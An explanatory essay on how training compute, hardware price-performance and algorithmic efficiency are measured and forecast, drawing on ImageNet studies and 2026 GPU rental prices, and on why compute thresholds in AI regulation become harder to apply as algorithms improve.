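# Why algorithmic progress is harder to forecast than hardware, and what that means for compute thresholds

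## How money, chips and algorithms combine in a trained model

Chatbots and other modern AI systems run on models, which are very large collections of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these parameters little by little as it works through a body of data. More training generally produces a more capable model, but it costs money because it takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. A developer on a fixed budget can still improve its models as chips get cheaper, so the same money buys more calculations, and as researchers find better algorithms and data, so each calculation achieves more. Progress in chips is easier to measure and project than progress in algorithms and data. This difference matters outside the industry because several laws use the number of calculations in training to determine which AI models they regulate.

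### Counting the calculations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and people confuse the two measures because their abbreviations look alike. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a study of how regulators use training compute, converts one to the other for an Nvidia A100 chip. The chip has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, so in a week at that speed it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

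For a language model there is a shortcut that needs only two numbers, the count of parameters N and the count of tokens D (words or pieces of words) that the model reads in training:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by the research institute Epoch AI, explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. This is the forward pass, and it ends in a prediction. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. It takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. Together they add four FLOP per parameter, for a total of six. Language-model researchers have used the figure since *Scaling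 Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early study of how such models improve with size.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. About 400 A100 chips running at peak speed could do this in a week. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 40% of peak speed, finishing in a week would take about 1,000 chips.

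The shortcut suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, N should count only the active parameters. The formula also omits computation that grows with the length of the passage the model processes at once, which is small as long as the model's layers are wide relative to that length. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model generates answers and is trained on their scores, needs a separate calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) keeps the factor of 6 for the learning step, then adds one forward pass to generate the answers and another to compare them with a reference copy of the model. The total is about ten FLOP per parameter per generated token.

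The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reached. The Commission applies this to a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. Assuming the chips reached half of that peak, it arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It lets developers use either method, provided the estimate is accurate to within 30%. It also counts a fast, low-precision operation the same as a slower, high-precision one.

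### From compute to performance

A FLOP count measures the computation used to train a model. Researchers most often measure the resulting model by its pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. To calculate the loss, researchers give the finished model text it has not seen and check how much probability it assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same information on another scale, as Pachocki (2026) notes in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A perplexity of 10, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.3, means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of later stages. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities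 for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which is where models learn to write working code and solve science problems.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the size of the training run. One much-used version, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, has this form:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Here E, A and B are constants. E is the loss that remains however large the run, because text is never perfectly predictable. Each doubling of the parameters cuts the second term by about 21%, and each doubling of the training tokens cuts the third by about 18%. Because returns diminish in a regular way, a developer can estimate from small runs how a large one will turn out.

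The constants and exponents are specific to one training recipe. A model with a different architecture, training method or data may follow a different curve and reach the same loss with less compute. The compute-equivalent gain measures the horizontal distance between the old curve and the new one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines it as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model with the improvement and C′ is the compute the best run without the improvement would need to perform equally well. If the old recipe needs 5 × 10^24 FLOP to match what the new one does with 10^24, the gain is 5.

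In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the AI company Magic reports that its training recipe needed about 50 times fewer FLOP than DeepSeek's to match DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading model with downloadable weights.

The ratio depends on the choice of baseline and the choice of test. A gain over a poor recipe is larger than a gain over a good one, and Davidson and colleagues' survey shows how much the test can matter. Toolformer, a small language model that learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken roughly 20 times as much training compute. On question answering, the comparison available to Davidson and colleagues supported a gain of only 7 or more. The difference between tests was more extreme for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. It showed a gain above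 3,900 at following instructions and none on many standard language tests. These figures are rough, and most are lower bounds drawn from other people's published results, but they show that an algorithmic gain has to be stated for a particular task.

Gains like these can be expressed as a doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. For a quantity that multiplies by g each year, the doubling time is 12 / log₂(g) months, so fourfold annual growth means doubling every six months, and threefold growth means doubling about every seven and a half months. Writers on algorithms sometimes use the halving time of the compute needed to reach a fixed performance, which equals the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency.

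### The identity

Money, chips and algorithms can now go into one line:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first two factors multiply to give raw training compute, the number of operations actually performed. The third is the compute-equivalent gain from algorithms since a reference date, and it equals 1 on that date. Epoch AI used this decomposition in a 2023 forecasting model, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the product of all three as the raw computation one would have needed for the same performance "without any algorithmic innovation". To calculate FLOP per dollar, Epoch AI multiplied a chip's speed by the number of seconds it would work before replacement, then divided by its price.

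Suppose a developer spends $7 million at 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, which buys about 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimated this price in 2024, using what they call a rather optimistic assumption about chip rental. If algorithms have become three times as efficient since the reference date, the run amounts to 3 × 10^25 effective FLOP, although the chips still perform only 10^25 operations.

Because the factors multiply, a percentage error in any one of them causes the same percentage error in the product, and an error in a yearly rate compounds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-4. Raw training compute grew about 10,000-fold between them. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year for four years, it added a further factor of about 80, and effective compute grew some 800,000-fold. With the same figure for raw compute, a yearly doubling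 of efficiency would add a factor of 16, for total growth of 160,000-fold, and a yearly quadrupling would add a factor of 256, for about 2.6 million-fold.

The identity assumes that algorithmic efficiency is one number that applies equally to small and large runs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) avoids this assumption by describing two conversions in sequence: price-performance turns dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency, as a whole curve, turns operations into performance. The identity also treats hardware and software gains as separate, but the paper notes that some advances mix the two. When developers learn to train with numbers that have fewer bits, chips perform more operations per second and FLOP per dollar rises, though part of that gain comes from the training methods that made the lower precision workable.

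### What outsiders can see

FLOP per dollar is the most public of the three factors. Chip makers publish peak speeds on their datasheets, and cloud companies post rental prices. Discounts are private, and so is the share of peak speed that a developer achieves. For large training runs, that share is usually between 30% and 50%, according to *Estimation*, the method page for Epoch AI's database of models, so not knowing it adds less than a factor of two of uncertainty.

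Spending on a particular training run is harder to know, and outsiders often infer it from an estimate of training compute. The accuracy of that estimate depends on what the developer discloses. Epoch AI sorts its compute estimates into three classes, which it expects to be right within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in 90% of cases. It gives GPT-4 as an example of the least precise class, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports of the training time and hardware. Regulators can get a better figure by requiring the developer, which knows how much compute it used, to report it. Heim and Koessler add that the company renting out the chips could confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data.

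Analysts have to infer algorithmic efficiency because no invoice or datasheet records it. They compare how much compute was used to train models that perform alike, so any error in the compute figures carries over into the estimated efficiency gain. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks researchers to publish their figures partly because it is hard to separate the contributions of scale and new algorithms without them. When a company discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores by assuming that the model is about as efficient as others of its time. Using such an estimate to measure the model's efficiency would be circular, and Epoch AI advises leaving these entries out of any study of compute against performance.

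The developer is better placed because it can train small models with the old and new recipes and compare the curves, but it seldom publishes the results. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that laboratories rarely share even their pretraining loss. OpenAI did so in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the release, which gave scores for 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Anthropic followed in December with a curve for its models. Loss depends on the text a model has to predict, so a score on one company's private code can't be compared directly with a score on any other text.

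### What a line in FLOP holds fixed

Some laws use a compute threshold, a number of training FLOP above which their rules apply. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25. The reasoning is based on scaling laws, which show that models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. But a threshold fixes only the amount of raw compute, so more developers can reach it as hardware gets cheaper, and models trained at the threshold can do more as algorithms improve.

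Heim and Koessler draw this distinction, and it is easy to lose, because from a buyer's point of view the two kinds of progress look alike. Pilz and colleagues show as much for a fixed budget. Whether the improvement comes from chips or algorithms, a given performance gets cheaper, which they call the access effect, and a given sum buys more performance, the performance effect. The two come apart only when someone holds the number of operations still. Take the $7 million run again, with a line at 10^25 FLOP, and double one factor at a time:

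| | Cost of reaching the line | A model at the line performs like an original run of | Compute needed for the original performance | Cost of the original performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $7 million | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | $7 million |
| Chips give twice the FLOP per dollar | $3.5 million | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | $3.5 million |
| Algorithms are twice as efficient | $7 million | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | $3.5 million |

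The two improvements have the same effect in the last column, which shows what matters to the buyer, but different effects in the column before it. After the improvement in chips, a developer who wants the original performance still has to perform 10^25 operations, so the law still applies, and it covers more developers than before because more can afford that much computation. After the improvement in algorithms, the same performance takes 5 × 10^24 operations, so the model falls below the law's threshold.

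## How hardware price-performance is measured, and how steady it has been

Price-performance is the computing speed that a given sum of money buys. The faster it improves, the faster the cost of reaching a compute threshold falls. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts it in FLOP per second per dollar, adjusted for inflation. Most of the chips in such charts are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for graphics and games but also suit the matrix multiplications that make up most of an AI model's work.

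### From datasheets to a growth rate

Measuring hardware price-performance starts with a list of chips and their release dates. Epoch AI maintains a list of more than 180 AI chips and takes their speeds from manufacturers' datasheets.

Measuring price-performance also requires a price for each chip, which is often harder to find. Nvidia has over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, but it usually doesn't announce retail prices for its best ones, and large customers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia chips for *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), and had to drop about a third of them from every calculation that involved dollars. Rental prices are an alternative, but they include electricity and the owner's profit, and they fluctuate with demand. Studies of long trends mostly use purchase prices from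 around the time of release.

The speed is the hardware's peak speed in a stated number format, and formats differ in how many bits (binary digits) they use to store a number. The 32-bit format, FP32, keeps about seven decimal digits. The 16-bit format, FP16, is less precise but faster, and AI developers have been moving towards formats with fewer bits.

Dividing speed by price gives one point per chip. Since the points tend to grow by a percentage each year, the analyst fits a straight line to their logarithms:

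ln(Y) = ln(α) + β × t

Here Y is price-performance, t is the release date in years and α is the starting level. The slope β gives an annual growth rate of e^β − 1 and a doubling time of ln(2) / β. A slope of 0.28, for example, means growth of 32% a year and a doubling about every two and a half years.

### Estimates since 2022

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found almost exactly that slope in a 2022 study for Epoch AI. Using the FP32 speeds of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, they estimated that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. Earlier estimates for GPUs, based on smaller datasets, ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

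Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also looked at two subsets of GPUs. The price-performance of the 26 GPUs common in machine-learning research doubled every 2.07 years, but with so few chips the interval was wide (1.54 to 3.13 years) and easily included the overall rate. They suspected that part of the difference came from laboratories buying better chips as their budgets grew. The 57 GPUs with the best price-performance in a given month improved more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52). They settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and called anything below two or above three implausible.

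Newer estimates are mostly faster:

| Source | Chips | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, FP32 | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Epoch AI | 26 machine-learning GPUs, FP32 | 2006–2021 | 40% | 2.07 years |
| Epoch AI | 57 best-value GPUs, FP32 | 2006–2021 | 26% | 2.95 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, FP32 | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
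| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, FP16 | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

The last row uses a different method. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total computing power of all AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them, so chips that sell in larger numbers count for more. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year.

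The studies in the table used different methods as well as covering different periods, so their figures don't by themselves show an acceleration. The 2022 study gave an obscure gaming card the same weight as a chip that filled data centres. The FP16 figure from Del Sozzo and colleagues includes a one-time jump. Nvidia's data-centre chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the series uses the 32-bit speed of the older ones. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time. Together, 16-bit hardware and tensor cores raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

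The 49% figure is also based on only three years, and growth was uneven. Price-performance grew by just 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 to its Blackwell generation. A given chip's price-performance improves little while it is on sale. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 offered 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, while a GB300, a late Blackwell chip, offered 133% more than the H100 did. Hardware therefore improves mainly in jumps between generations, and the trend looks smooth only over several of them. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it 37 times better value. That is again about 49% a year over nine years, although the comparison starts just before tensor cores arrived.

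### Why the trend holds together

Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* attributes improvements in chips to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing advances, and designs specialised for AI. Each new generation combines many such changes, so slow progress on one tends to have little effect on the overall gain.

Manufacturers also publish their plans, because customers have to design buildings and power supplies around chips that don't exist yet. AMD's roadmap, according to AIMultiple, schedules its MI500 chips for 2027 and the MI600 for 2028. Investment is also visible early. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and lists a Meta site that should have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. *直击英伟达财报电话会* (王 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese account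 of Nvidia's earnings call that November, reports that the company's purchase commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mostly through multi-year contracts for memory. Outsiders can learn a good deal from this about how many chips there will be and how fast they will run, although it doesn't determine what a chip will cost.

Once a chip is on sale, anyone can rent one for an hour and measure its speed, so users would soon discover any exaggeration in the datasheet. Training recipes get no such check because they stay inside the laboratories.

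### How wrong a steady trend can be

Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers who study technology costs use the name more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The main alternative is Wright's law, proposed in 1936, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

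In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested both laws, along with several others, on historical cost data. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law "not far behind", according to their summary as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). The two are hard to tell apart because they predict the same path whenever production grows at a constant rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases, so agreement between them gives a forecaster little reassurance.

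Knowing which law wins does not tell anyone how far to trust it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took that up by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, and μ is the drift, the average yearly change in y, which is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. The last term, n, is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. An ordinary trend line instead assumes that cost returns to the line after a bad year.

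To forecast τ years ahead, one estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it from today's cost. Two things can then go wrong. The estimated drift may be off, and that error grows in proportion to τ. New shocks also arrive each year. If ε is the resulting error in the logarithm of cost, its expected square, measured in units of the estimated noise, is

E[(ε / K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

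The τ term inside the last bracket comes from accumulated shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift perfectly. The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction in front accounts for the need to estimate K as well, and it matters only when m is small.

The cost of transistors, for example, fell by about 39% a year over 38 years of data (μ = −0.50, K = 0.24). A forecast based on the whole record would be a further twelvefold fall in five years and a nearly 150-fold fall in ten. By the formula, its typical error is a factor of 1.8 after five years and 2.4 after ten. With the same noise but only the last five changes as data, the typical error would be a factor of 2.9 after five years and 6.4 after ten. Unlike these forecast errors, the 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years in Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's 2022 GPU study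 covers only uncertainty about the past average rate and leaves out future shocks.

Farmer and Lafond checked their formula by hindcasting. From each past date, they fitted the model to the previous five changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, from beer to solar panels. The errors grew with the horizon much as the theory predicts, once they allowed for part of one year's shock carrying over to the next. Their data include several clear breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to spoil the forecasts.

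The test makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept only those whose costs had clearly fallen over the full record. Nuclear power, which got more expensive, was among the 13 they dropped, and a forecaster in the past would not have known to exclude it. They also found that faster-improving technologies are usually noisier. Their fitted line gives a K of about 0.40 for a technology that improved as fast as transistors. Transistors had a K of only 0.24, so they were unusually steady for their speed, while DRAM memory chips, at 0.38, were close to the line.

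### Fewer bits per number

Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed, so the measured growth rate depends heavily on which number formats are compared. The best-known case is Huang's law, named after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang. According to its 2024 version, the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips rose 1,000-fold in eight years. This compares 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 20,000 trillion 4-bit ones. The later figure also assumes sparsity, a shortcut available when at least half the numbers are zero. The change of format accounts for a factor of about 4 and sparsity for another 2, which leaves a still remarkable gain of about 130-fold. The factor of 8 can't be repeated in the same way, because another fourfold cut in bits would leave only one per number.

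The choice of number format can even reverse the trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues show that Nvidia's top chips have been getting slower since 2022 for scientific work that needs 64-bit numbers. This is because Nvidia now prioritizes the formats that AI uses.

Epoch AI's 2026 series multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits, so a switch from 16 bits to 8 counts as no gain. This is a sensible way to track engineering progress, but the European Commission counts operations equally at any precision for its compute threshold. A developer that learns to train in 8 bits can therefore reach 10^25 FLOP for about half the money, and the bit-adjusted series would show no change.

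### Peak speed and achieved speed

Datasheet speeds assume that a chip runs at its boost clock, which it can hold only briefly before it overheats. They also assume that data always arrive in time. In Nvidia's best chips, 16-bit speed has grown by 69% a year, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the processor, has grown by only 30%. The processor is therefore increasingly likely to be idle because data haven't arrived.

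As long as developers achieve a constant share of peak speed, achieved speed grows at the same rate as peak speed, whatever that share is. But if the share fell from 50% to 30% over five years, achieved speed would lose about 10% a year relative to the datasheet figure, which is a large part of the usual gain.

Peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in plain operations grew 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips. It applies to running trained models, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of pretraining. Reinforcement learning should benefit from these gains, though, because it spends much of its time generating answers.

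### Prices in 2026

Price changed more than performance in 2026. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute has historically fallen by around 30% a year, and describes a 30% rise over four months as the first sharp increase. SemiAnalysis reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* that the price of one-year H100 rental contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, with short-term capacity sold out for every type of GPU. By mid-October, H100 rental prices differed considerably depending on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for transactions and $3.53 for the median advertised rate.

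At 40% of peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP on rented H100s would have cost about $12 million at the October 2025 rate, $16.5 million at the March rate, and $19 million at the transaction price a year after the first. The last figure comes from a different index, so the comparison is rough, but the cost of reaching the threshold on this chip rose by roughly 60%. If price-performance had grown by 49% that year, the cost would have fallen by a third.

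Switching to newer chips only partly avoided the rise in rents. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in November that rents for the B300, a Blackwell chip, had risen by more than 60% since its launch, and that some customers had renewed contracts for H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price. Nvidia has an incentive to advertise strong demand, but the rental indexes also show rents rising. Supply costs were rising too, and Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that they led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028.

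Kress's explanation was that the price of using AI models had dropped by nearly 60% since May, and that the resulting surge in use had pushed up demand for chips. Todd similarly argues that the price of compute should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, because each chip can then do more valuable work. If that is right, the two factors in the effective-compute identity are not independent, and uncertainty about algorithms adds some uncertainty to forecasts of hardware prices.

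Epoch AI's 49% figure reflects none of this, because the series stops at the end of 2025 and gives nearly every chip a single price for its whole time on the market. The shortage may not last. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, days after Kress had told investors about the rising rents.

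## Estimates of algorithmic progress in image recognition

Researchers worked out how to estimate algorithmic progress by studying image recognition, where one test, ImageNet, stayed in use for a decade. ImageNet is a collection of labelled images, about 1.28 million of them for training, and a model's score is the share of new images it labels correctly. Researchers still use the methods from two ImageNet studies, published in 2020 and 2022, to estimate algorithmic progress in language models. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI nicknames these methods "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics".

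### A fixed target

The simpler method is to pick an old level of performance and track how little training compute it takes to match it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. Their retrained copy had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test images. They then took 15 later networks, mostly from public code, and worked out how much computation each needed to do at least as well:

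compute = passes through the data × images per pass × FLOP per image

The number of images is the same for every network, so only the other two factors matter for the comparison. Five of the 15 networks set a new record for the least compute:

| Network | Year | Passes through the data | Operations per image | Efficiency relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 billion | 1 |
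| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 billion | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 billion | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 billion | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 billion | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 billion | 44 |

To match AlexNet's accuracy, EfficientNet-b0 needed about 1/22 as many passes through the training data and half as many operations per image, which cut training compute 44-fold. Over seven years, the compute required halved about every 16 months. Moore's law in its original form would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

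Hernandez and Brown also made an early estimate of growth in effective compute. They multiplied the 25-fold gain up to 2018 by a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of the paper.

### What the 2012 target leaves out

ResNet-50, published in 2015, scored nearly 93% on the measure on which AlexNet scored 79.1%. This large advance doesn't appear in the record because ResNet-50 needed almost twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to reach 79.1%. ResNet's main idea does appear indirectly, because ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both use the residual connections it introduced, which let information skip past a layer.

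The record also leaves out the advances that first made AlexNet's performance possible. No earlier system had matched it, and nobody knows how much compute older methods would have needed to do so. Hernandez and Brown suspected that such gains could be 100-fold or more, and concluded that their 44-fold estimate was probably too low.

They were less worried about the exact accuracy target. Repeating the exercise with ResNet-50's accuracy, they found a tenfold efficiency gain, with the compute needed halving every 17 months. The choice of task made more difference. In English-to-French translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, or by half about every six months. For the board game Go, they found an eightfold gain in about a year, though it came from a single research group.

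Six data points are few for a seven-year trend, and none fall between 2014 and 2017. Hernandez and Brown compare their result with software for a family of scheduling and planning problems, which doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. They attribute the smoothness of that trend partly to averaging over the benchmark's 1,892 problems. Progress measured on a single image test is not averaged in this way.

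Each point also depends on how the network was trained. A standard recipe sharply cuts the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, after every 30 passes. Many networks reached the target at pass 31, just after the first cut. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate gradually instead, the measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. A fourfold increase equals two of the about five and a half doublings in the whole record.

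The starting point is also uncertain. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, so if its developers had stopped there, the overall gain would have been 30-fold. This affects the trend less, lengthening the halving time by only about two months.

Finally, the 44-fold figure covers only the final training run. EfficientNet's design came partly from an automated search over many candidate networks, and the figure excludes the compute used for that search.

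OpenAI planned to keep the record up to date in a public repository, but a January 2025 listing of the repository, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), shows no changes after June 2020.

### Adding time to a scaling law

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, dropped the fixed target. They collected the published results of over a hundred ImageNet models, at whatever accuracy each had reached, and fitted one equation to all of them:

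P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

P is the share of test images for which the model's top prediction is correct. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. C and D are the logarithms of effective compute and effective data. Compute and images are measured relative to AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. With the fitted constants α₁ = 0.889 and β₁ = 1.783, AlexNet's predicted accuracy is σ(α₁) × σ(β₁) = 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, compared with its actual accuracy of about 63%.

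The year terms are the new element. They let accuracy rise over time with no increase in compute or data, and Erdil and Besiroglu attribute that rise to better algorithms. At high accuracy the equation comes close to a familiar scaling law:

1 − P ≈ A / compute^0.154 + B / images^0.063

In this scaling law, A and B shrink as algorithms improve, instead of staying constant as usual. A falls by about 15% a year and B by about 2%.

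A year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159 to C, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln(2), or 0.107. A year of progress is therefore equivalent to about one and a half doublings of compute, or one doubling every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated their headline figure by bootstrapping. They drew new datasets at random from their own, allowing repeats, and fitted the equation to each. The average doubling time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months.

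The central estimate is 2.5-fold growth per year, with an interval from 1.4-fold to about tenfold. Expressed as a doubling time in months, the interval's upper end is seven times its lower end. The same ratio was 1.2 in Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's study of GPU price-performance, also from 2022.

### Why the interval is so wide

The doubling time is a ratio of two coefficients, and the data determine neither of them well. The 95% interval for α_year is 0.028 to 0.212. Across that range, with the other coefficient held fixed, the doubling time falls from almost four years to six months. Later models also tended to use more compute, so it is hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time.

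Erdil and Besiroglu attribute much of the difficulty to their dataset, which is small and consists mostly of models from the later years. They found that very different sets of coefficients could fit it about equally well. In 2% to 5% of the resampled datasets, depending on the version of the equation, the best fit jumped to a very different set. They stabilised the final version with mild prior assumptions that pull the coefficients towards zero. Since they resampled only 100 times, a handful of fits determine the ends of the interval. The compute figures are also estimates, because most papers didn't report total training compute and it had to be worked out from each network's design and number of passes.

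The interval is wide even though it assumes that algorithms improved at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred to estimate each year separately but had too few models, and they warn that their result is not evidence of a steady pace. Ho and Whitfill (2025) also had to assume constant progress in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, because they had only average growth rates from existing estimates for vision and other fields. For hardware, Farmer and Lafond could estimate the size of yearly shocks because they had long series of costs. No comparable data exist for vision algorithms, so a forecaster can't calculate how much next year's progress is likely to differ from the average.

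### Dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu also used the equation to divide the improvement among compute, data and algorithms. They took an older model and a newer one, and changed the older model's year, compute and data to the newer one's values, one at a time. The gain from each change depends on the order, so they averaged it over all six orders. This average is called a Shapley value.

The split depends heavily on which models they compared:

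| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The first row has no figure for data because the amount of data did not change. Overall, algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the study, rounds the totals to 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data. Most of the algorithmic share came from using compute better, which explained between 4 and 11 times as much of the gain as using data better. The estimate for β_year was too small to distinguish from zero.

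These percentages describe what changed between models, not what caused the change. A commenter on a 2023 forum post, *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, argued that researchers would never have found many of the better algorithms without cheap computing to test them on. If so, freezing compute would have prevented more than 45% of the progress.

### Sixteen months or nine

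The two studies used the same benchmark, but their central estimates of the doubling time differ almost twofold. Doubling every nine months for seven years would produce about a 650-fold gain, compared with Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold.

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that the low target is one reason for the gap between nine months and 16, but their own estimates imply that it explains little of it. They estimated halving times of 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80%, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.67 months for 88%. At AlexNet's own accuracy, about 63%, the estimate is still between seven and eight months. The sharp drop at 88% makes sense because σ(C) can't exceed 1 in their equation, so a 2012 algorithm trained on AlexNet's images could never exceed 86%, however much compute it used. Near such a ceiling, a small improvement in algorithms replaces an enormous amount of compute.

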